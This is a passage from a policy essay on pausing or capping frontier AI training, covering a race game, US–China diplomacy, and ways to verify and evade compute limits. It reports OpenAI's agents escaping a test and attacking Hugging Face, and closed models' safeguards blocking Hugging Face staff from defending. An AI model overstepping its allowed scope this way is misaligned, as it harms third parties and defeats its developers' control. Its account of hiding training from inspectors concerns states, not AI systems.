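Later evidence has counted against their doubts about what language models can do. By 2026 AI agents could do long software jobs by themselves and had broken into another company's systems. LeCun still thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he thinks a different approach could. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company building systems meant to learn how the physical world works. If he is right, a compute cap designed around language models could miss the systems that matter most.

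Ng has consistently objected mainly to regulation. In July 2025 he regretted that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He argued that lobbyists can most easily win anti-competitive rules when a technology is new and poorly understood. This is a good reason to distrust licensing schemes written by the largest companies, but a weaker objection to a ceiling on computation that restricts those companies first.

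The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four responded that the letter ignored the harm AI companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from the companies responsible and added to the hype. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic content and disclose their training data. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna again criticised predictions of both salvation and doom as hype.

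Present harms do not rule out future ones, and the letter asked for watermarks and legal liability as well as a pause. But the four researchers are right that a halt on new training would leave existing products on the market and most of the harms on their list in place. Their point about responsibility became more relevant when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The software acted in ways its makers had not intended, but OpenAI had chosen to run the test and failed to contain it.

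The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University told Scientific American in June 2026 that he saw no real cause for concern. He considered the growing share of code that AI wrote at Anthropic a sign of useful technology rather than "a great leap". He also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. OpenAI has paused twice since then, but briefly and alone, so Giansiracusa may still be right that companies will not slow down together.

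If the danger is imaginary, both a pause and a treaty waste time and money. Someone who only doubts the danger could still accept a short pause as a modest precaution, but a treaty depends on governments remaining convinced for decades. A long period without a disaster would strengthen the sceptics' case, even if the treaty had prevented one.

### How much time restraint could buy

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of states could control computing power well enough to be fairly confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years. He is much less hopeful about decades. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the computing power used at the frontier could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and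 a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

A halt of a few years could still be very valuable, because researchers would solve the easier safety problems first. Carlsmith would use the time for alignment research, much of it done by AI systems. He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and concentrate on a ban. If a halt fails after three years, the world will need whatever safety researchers have learned by then.

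He therefore favours continuing restraint at each new level of AI, with standards that developers can realistically meet before moving to the next. He objects to demanding a formal proof of safety, or near-total scientific agreement, before development can resume. Pandemics and wars remain possible during a halt, and illicit projects may be catching up. A regulator should therefore compare the risk of continuing with the risk of waiting another year, and repeat the comparison as the evidence changes.

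## Would rival companies and states stop too?

A regulator can make its own country's developers wait another year, but foreign developers may carry on. Rivals who distrust each other will find it hard to stop together. A small two-player game shows that this is also true of rivals who trust each other but disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, or two countries, each decide whether to race, meaning to continue frontier training at full speed, or to hold. Finishing level is worth 5 to each side, leading alone is worth 10 and falling behind is worth 0. If anyone races, a catastrophe follows with probability p, and both sides get −20 instead. A developer that races alone therefore expects

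10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

The same sum gives the other results.

| One side's choice | If the rival holds | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 | −20p |
| Race | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25p |

If a rival races, racing is better than holding by 5 − 5p, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A side that holds alone still faces the danger, and it falls behind if the catastrophe never comes.

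If its rival holds, a side does better by racing when 10 − 30p > 5, which means p is below 1/6, or about 17%. Below that threshold, each side races whatever the other does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 10%, both sides end up with 2.5 when they could have had 5 by holding. Above 1/6, each side prefers to hold if it is sure that the other will, so the situation is an assurance game.

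The further p rises above 1/6, the less sure each side has to be. If q is the probability that the rival holds, holding is the better choice when

q > (1 − p) ÷ 5p

| Probability of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival will hold |
|---|---|
| 10% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 17% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% |

Two frightened rivals can stop with little trust in each other, while two relaxed ones will race even if they trust each other completely.

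The 1/6 threshold depends on the chosen payoffs and is not an empirical estimate. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, which may be closer to how people see extinction, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. But according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many US policymakers and think tanks believe that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins outright. If that belief raises the value of leading alone from 10 to 50, each side races as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 64%.

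### What inspectors change

At p = 10%, racing alone yields 7 and holding yields 5, so each side is tempted to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a racer with probability d and stop it before any catastrophe, leaving it with 3. A cheat now expects

3d + 7 × (1 − d) = 7 − 4d

which falls to 5 when d is one half. Anything better than an even chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating. If the penalty is heavier and leaves the racer with 0, a detection rate of 29% is enough. Inspectors can even restrain a government that sees no danger at all, though with the original penalty they would have to catch 71% of cheats.

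That government would first have to let the inspectors in. Suppose an agreement lowers each side's payoff by 1, because each gives up some AI products and has to reveal secrets. Both sides then get 4 under the agreement and 5 − 25p in an open race, where p is the risk, so signing makes sense only if p is above 4%. A government that puts the risk at 1% will refuse to sign, however good the inspectors are.

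The problem is worse when the two sides disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 5% and B puts it at 30%, A races whatever B does. B would pause if A did, but it knows A won't, so it races too. The less worried side in effect decides for both. Inspection equipment won't change that side's estimate of the risk, so disagreement about the danger is as big an obstacle as distrust.

### What the game leaves out

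Real races have more than two players. If a developer has five rivals and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. At p = 25%, that is just below the confidence the developer needs, although 90% would be more than enough with a single rival.

The two sides also start level in this game. If a joint halt instead froze an existing lead, so that the leader got 7 and the follower 3, the leader would be tempted to cheat only if p were below 10%. A follower that could overtake during the halt would be tempted if p were below 23%, but one that could only draw level would be tempted only if p were below 8%. A short halt, which leaves less time to overtake, therefore gives the follower much less reason to cheat than a long one.

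Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips, not talent, holds Chinese laboratories back. If that is right, American export controls make it harder for China to overtake the United States during a short pause. They also give China a reason to demand more chips in return for joining one.

Detection may also be unequal. American critics of arms control with China expect Beijing to accept the benefits of an agreement while shielding its own companies from enforcement. If inspectors would catch 80% of cheats in one country and 30% in the other, then at p = 10% only the first country has good reason to comply, and its government can see this before signing.

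### Three ways of stopping

In the game, a unilateral pause is always a mistake, because the developer that pauses gives up 5 − 5p without changing the probability of catastrophe. That conclusion is too harsh, since having one fewer company at the frontier probably lowers the danger a little, and its example might persuade others to pause. But the game explains why companies that say they are worried keep training.

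A conditional pause can work well. If A holds only as long as B does, and sees at once when B starts to race, B can't race alone. B then gets 5 if it holds and 5 − 25p if both race, so it holds if it sees any danger at all. But if B can train in secret for a year before A notices, B is again tempted to cheat.

A treaty adds a penalty for violations, so it can work even if detection is slower or less reliable. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties to their agreement will not trust one another, so they rely on verification. But a treaty requires both governments to believe in the danger strongly enough to accept its burdens, while a conditional promise between companies does not.

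### The companies

At p = 25%, a company whose rivals are racing expects −1.25 if it races and −5 if it holds. Its staff can therefore believe that AI may well kill them and still think it better to continue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry in September, described something close to this. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

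There is some evidence that if one company went first, the others would follow. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman added that companies could start safety work before Congress passed a law or exempted them from competition law. OpenAI also delayed going public that year while it continued its safety work.

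These are modest sacrifices compared with a stop. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind its rivals, so we can infer little from Altman's response about what he would do if Anthropic stopped training for a year. Not every company backed the calls for new rules, either. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who did not.

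### The American position

President Trump replied to Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that the United States should stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged, however, that "we could put guardrails".

In the game's terms, Trump sees the probability of catastrophe as close to zero and the prize for leading as very large. A government with those beliefs races whatever its rival does, so a Chinese promise to stop would not by itself persuade it to stop too. It could still agree to rules where it sees little to gain from racing.

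Nine days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He called the Department of Justice the country's guardrail.

That week, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy don't fully match. That seems fair, though a president can warn a rival about accidents without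 wanting to slow AI development.

Bessent defends the race on safety grounds. In November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The game assumes that racing creates the danger. If Bessent is right, falling behind is also dangerous, which weakens the case for holding. His argument works best for misuse by a foreign state. It hardly addresses loss of control, because a country can also lose control of its own models.

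### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The September summit produced two agreements on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both under its seventh item. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The channel cannot replace inspection, because each government decides what to report. It may be more useful for changing beliefs, because a government that reports losing control of a model gives its rival evidence of the danger and has little reason to exaggerate it.

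The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. A treaty that bans superintelligence would have to define the word carefully if one party already uses it for chatbots too.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

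Bessent gave a more definite account on 20 November, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first commitment would require people to stay involved throughout an operation, whereas an officer could satisfy the second by approving the operation at the start, even if software then picked every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

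The Chinese accounts do not include a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. In the agency's longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) add that Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

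| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on "super intelligence", to meet by November; a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI, to meet in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Minimum guardrails, not defined; humans involved in military decisions | More communication and coordination; AI always under human control |

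Neither account includes any limit on training models. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Chinese officials and experts have said

Chinese officials have consistently asked for cooperation. Four days after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries, as the leading AI powers, needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In September, Xi told Trump that they could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

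Keeping AI under human control is compatible with building it as fast as possible. Xi Jinping has not publicly offered to slow frontier training, with or without the United States. Washington has not tested his willingness by making an offer of its own, so there is little evidence either way about whether China would stop.

Chinese experts differ in how they read the American side. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". According to Asia Times, other commentators and Chinese state media thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and most thought this would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Washington did tighten its controls with the November chip limits. Someone who already believes the United States talks about safety to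 protect its lead will probably see a proposed halt the same way.

The United States and China have also wanted different things from their talks. The United States sent technical experts to their 2024 AI meeting in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. China treated that dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

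In 2026 trade negotiators took over much of the work on both sides. Fudan University regarded them as a fairly frequent and stable channel, but expected them to steer the talks towards export controls. Career tariff negotiators also can't judge whether a model is dangerous. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the presidents' support would produce "a channel rather than a process", which describes the September result well.

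The Center for American Progress had advised both governments to use their September dialogue to discuss loss of control and how they might slow development, but not to expect a treaty from it. The published outcomes mention risks in general but not the pace of development.

### The calls at the United Nations

Other governments were more willing to discuss the pace of AI development. During the General Assembly's opening week in September, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

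Most of these countries have no frontier developer to stop, but they can make leading the race less valuable. Aguirre wants every country to bar AI companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. If this lowered the value of leading alone from 10 to 7, the threshold above which each side would hold, provided the other did, would fall from about 17% to about 7%. Twenty-two countries together might achieve some of this effect, particularly if the rest of the European Union joined them.

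Some poorer countries worry instead that safety measures will keep technology from them. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that such measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China offers those countries a share in AI, so it will be hard to win their support for a treaty that offers them only restrictions.

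Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council an example of what such countries fear. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they used an openly released Chinese model instead. Delangue considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

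### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei would answer this distrust by starting with the agreements that governments would be least tempted to break. Governments would first ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They would then agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. The last and hardest agreement to reach would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

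The game helps explain this order. A government gains no lead over its rival by letting terrorists design a pathogen, so it has little reason to break a ban. Testing is harder to agree on because it may reveal how good a country's models are. A speed limit is hardest because it restricts what both sides are racing for.

Amodei argues that even this last step, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared it to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is helpful in that two countries that slow down equally keep their relative positions. But a missile above the limit adds only a little to an arsenal, whereas a country that secretly ignored a speed limit on AI might build a system that made its rival's obsolete. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*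 (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties.

If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, the two countries have begun with something like the most limited kind of agreement, a restriction on one narrow use. The next steps don't follow automatically. Checking a ban on using AI for biological weapons involves monitoring what users do with finished models, while enforcing a speed limit on AI development requires monitoring researchers inside the laboratories. Amodei told the Security Council that after the first small agreements, governments should build systems to verify each other's commitments. A speed limit would depend on those systems. He regards embedded evaluators as the key step towards verifying any such limit.

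### Sabotage instead of agreement

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, now a supporter of a pause, set out the best-known version of this idea in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by spying and covert interference with training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and in the worst case by bombing data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

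In the game, the saboteur replaces the inspector. At p = 10%, and with a payoff of 3 for a sabotaged racer, the threat deters racing if there is more than a 50% chance that spies detect the project and the sabotage also works. If spies detect 80% of projects and 60% of attacks succeed, the combined chance is 48%, which is slightly too low.

Sabotage has one advantage over a treaty, which is that the two sides don't have to agree about the danger. A government that dismisses warnings about loss of control will still act to stop a rival from dominating the world. For an administration like Trump's, the fear of a rival's dominance may be a more persuasive reason to limit what any one country builds than the fear of losing control of AI.

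But the threat only deters a country from pulling ahead of its rival. If the United States and China improve their models at the same speed, neither has a reason to attack, and the danger to both keeps growing. A government would also have to decide when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for domination. If it strikes too early, it may start a war between nuclear powers, and if it waits too long, the rival's system may be able to defend itself. Recursive self-improvement makes the timing harder because much of the progress may come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

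States could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by telling each other which projects would provoke one and letting each other verify that nobody was pursuing them. They would then have negotiated much of what a treaty requires, but they would punish cheating by bombing.

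## Can a stop be checked and enforced?

Unless a government is willing to bomb a rival's data centres, it needs a way to verify that the rival has stopped. Inspectors would have to find the advanced chips, learn who controls them, check what they are computing, and make sure scientists are not continuing forbidden research. According to Fortune (2026), AI laboratories also want the government to verify any slowdown among companies.

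### Finding the chips

Large data centres are the easiest to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines that carry this much power are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. A government might hide a data centre in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so they suggest that inspectors check every smelter.

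Inspectors would trace smaller clusters through sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that controlling this narrow supply chain could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Such control would not recover chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Police would need informants and undercover buyers to trace them.

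The draft treaty comes with a schedule for the search. Its training times assume eight-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to train at the draft's ceiling | Deadline for finding it | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
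| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, undercover purchases |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payment for surrendered chips, undercover purchases |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first complete a run at the ceiling. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's own text. No government has attempted such a search.

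Chips could also report their own location. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software, which covers more than 100,000 chips so far. A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its response. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip is at most 100 kilometres of cable away.

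In practice, this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Nvidia's signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the H100. A well-resourced state could also make a chip appear to be somewhere else, so the tracking is more useful against smugglers than against governments. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory, was still before Congress.

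### Who controls them

A chip's location does not show who is using it, so the American rule of 16 November also covers chips that Chinese companies rent remotely (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*).

Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do, but a determined customer could still rent through shell companies or split a large job among several providers so that each sees only a modest order. A shared register of customers would expose split jobs, but companies would object to revealing their clients to competitors.

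Owners could also move chips between inspections. To prevent this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests continuous camera surveillance of the chips and security checks at the perimeter. Nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at sites around the world, so this kind of monitoring needs little new technology, but it does require governments to let the inspectors in.

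### What the chips are computing

The owner of a large, declared data centre could cheat without hidden chips. At the speeds assumed in the table, a centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in twelve days by diverting 1% of its capacity. Inspectors would have to detect that diversion while the rest of the centre handled customers' queries.

A crude solution is to slow the connections between chips. With current methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slower connections would let a company keep serving an existing chatbot but prevent it from training a large new one. This is less effective against reinforcement learning, because chips then spend much of their time running the model, which is a lot like ordinary use.

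*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) showed in November that the current flowing into a chip can expose training hidden behind a declared task. The method compares the current with a reference recording of the declared work. If someone cheating corrupts the recording, the comparison fails, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording as closely as the data centre.

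Another approach is to repeat some of the work. A device called a network tap copies the data that passes through a cable, so the operator can't choose what inspectors see. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the declared computations on a machine they trust and compare the results. If a fraction f of the declared work is false and they rerun n pieces of it, their chance of catching at least one false piece is

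1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 random samples gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Even a small sample can therefore deter a government that would cheat only if it expected to escape detection. But this calculation assumes that the tap captures all the traffic and that inspectors can recognise every mismatch, which is difficult because rounding can make two honest runs of the same model differ slightly.

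In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a pilot of this system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100s. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Because Amodo has an interest in being optimistic about the tools it builds, Lucid's results may be a better guide. A rack holds at most a few dozen chips, and neither project shows that the methods work across 100,000.

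Secure reporting from inside the chip would be more convenient because inspectors would not have to be stationed at the data centre. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it was at least two years away. Scher and colleagues considered two to five years the most relevant estimate and expected that fitting it to older chips would take another year or two. On these estimates, a government could not rely on it in December 2026 to check another state's compliance.

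In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, thinks that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. MIRI's draft likewise requires members to switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify. The first months of a treaty would therefore be far more disruptive than a ban on new training sounds, because people would lose services that run on existing models.

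The AI researcher David Krueger prefers to avoid the technical problem. He told Canada's Parliament that the most robust approach is to stop making the chips and stop maintaining the factories that make them (openparliament.ca). A closed factory is easy to check, but developers could still train models on the chips they already have.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya does not expect governments to sign an agreement just because it can be verified, given the rewards they see in racing. But if leaders become frightened and have little time, tools that engineers have already tested could make an agreement possible.

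Inspectors could detect every training run and still miss some dangerous work. Now that models write most of the code at a frontier company, inspectors might need to know whether an existing model is designing its successor. Amodo's proposed checks could confirm which model is running, but inspectors would have to read researchers' requests, including any trade secrets in them, to learn what they are asking the model to do.

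### Whether forbidden research continues

Research leaves the least physical evidence. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

Keeping in touch with AI researchers is practical only if few of them matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A government could plausibly keep in touch with the companies' technical staff, but not with millions of people. It could also pay former AI researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

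Whistleblowers are the best hope of exposing a secret state project. The draft would void secrecy agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would not have whistleblowers paid, partly because governments might regard the payments as bribes to betray one's country. None of this requires new technology, but no international programme of this kind exists for AI.

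Automation weakens all these methods. If AI agents let a secret project run with 20 people instead of 500, fewer people could blow the whistle or be offered asylum. States have hidden much larger programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice altogether.

### Sites that nobody declared

Suppose American spies suspect a secret data centre in western China. The draft treaty lets a member request a challenge inspection. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours, and officials search any vehicles that leave in the meantime. Thousands of chips can't be removed in a day, but the records of what they computed might be erased.

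Before those 24 hours begin, the governing council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for this part of the draft, is stricter because its council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. Limits like this have defeated agreements before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections per year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, because outsiders could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty could similarly ban training in giant data centres but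 have no rule for small clusters or research.

### Why computation is an imperfect limit

Even if inspectors find every chip, a fixed limit on computation may become too loose as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years will match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to remain equally strict.

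Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Its central estimate was that the computation required halves every eight months, but the uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, which is wide enough to matter greatly to a treaty.

| Time for the requirement to halve | Fall in one year | Fall in three years | Equally strict limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
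| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At the fastest rate, the limit would have to fall below the threshold at which MIRI's draft requires developers to report anything. The present rate could be higher than threefold, because the study measured only gains in pretraining and its data end in 2023, before AI did much of the work of AI research. A treaty that restricted research would lower that rate, but nobody knows by how much.

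### Gains after training

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. MIRI's draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training because both change the model's parameters. It does not count better prompts, new software tools or extra time to reason, which do not change them. A company could use ten times as much computation on each answer and get a more capable system without further training.

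The draft's technical body would regularly test whether such methods had made models more dangerous. It could then change the rules for models on monitored chips, but a test result would come too late to help with a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

A developer could also use a large existing model to write the training data for a small new one. The computation used to write the data is not training, although the new model benefits from it. Inspectors could catch this by reviewing the data, which developers must submit for medium-sized runs, but runs below the reporting level would escape review.

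### Training spread over many sites

A cheat who can't hide 1,000 chips in one building might put 16 in each of 63 buildings. The chips at each site would draw about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can supply.

Slow connections are the main obstacle to training a model across several sites. In conventional training, the chips have to combine their changes to the model after every step, typically within seconds. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each site does 500 steps on its own before the results are combined, the same transfer adds an average of only about three seconds per step.

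In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, wherever they are, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing this rule at sites they don't know about. A scattered project does need more buildings, purchases and staff, so sales records and whistleblowers are more likely to expose it than satellites are.

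### How the burdens compare

The amount of inspection depends on how long the stop lasts and who takes part.

| | Six-month pause by a few companies | Pause under national law | Treaty lasting decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to check | A handful of developers with known data centres | Every large developer and cloud company in the country | Owners of more than sixteen H100s, chip factories, researchers and governments |
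| Tools available now | Embedded evaluators, electricity data, reports from staff | Subpoenas, searches, company records | Satellites, sales records and on-site inspectors |
| Tools still missing | An outside body that all the companies trust | A reliable way to recognise training on rented chips | Proven monitoring of chip use at full scale; checks on secret research |
| Hardest cheat to catch | Smaller experiments that prepare the next big run | Training in another country | A secret state project |

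The difficulty of verification is a weak argument against a six-month pause. Companies would have little time to build a secret data centre, and better algorithms would not weaken the limit much in that time. Many of their employees have also publicly asked for a slowdown, so managers who ordered a secret training run would risk being exposed by their own staff.

A national pause adds legal force, and courts can compel companies to disclose their records. But in the United States, the Constitution would require the government to compensate private owners if it seized their chips. The government would also have to check its own compliance whenever its military trained a model.

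Only a long treaty needs nearly all the measures described above, and it needs foreigners to do the checking. MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Generals might accept this, but a secret project is most likely to be in military data centres.

### Penalties, sanctions and export controls

Breaking a voluntary promise usually carries no penalty. The White House accord of September requires "robust internal controls" but sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). A national law can impose fines, dissolve companies and imprison executives.

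Punishing a state is much harder. Under MIRI's draft, an accused member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then demand closer monitoring, order the member to give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the United States and China can each veto a finding against itself. The council could use this procedure to discipline Brazil or France, but it could do little against the two countries whose violations would matter most. Each of those two would have to rely on its own trade restrictions against the other.

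Export controls work best against countries that can't make their own chips, which is nearly all of them. The main exception is China, which has a growing chip industry. Sanctions have a mixed record even against small states. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

They also describe penalties that would work through the hardware. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. Either measure would let countries punish withdrawal from the treaty without using military force. But a government could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, and hackers might learn to use it too. Neither country is likely to accept these risks while hospitals and banks depend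 on the same data centres. Another option is to put important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate them.

### Force against states outside the agreement

The most disputed article of MIRI's draft authorises members to use force. If there is credible evidence that any state, including one that never signed the treaty or has left it, is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy them in a military strike. Members should try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless there is no time. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

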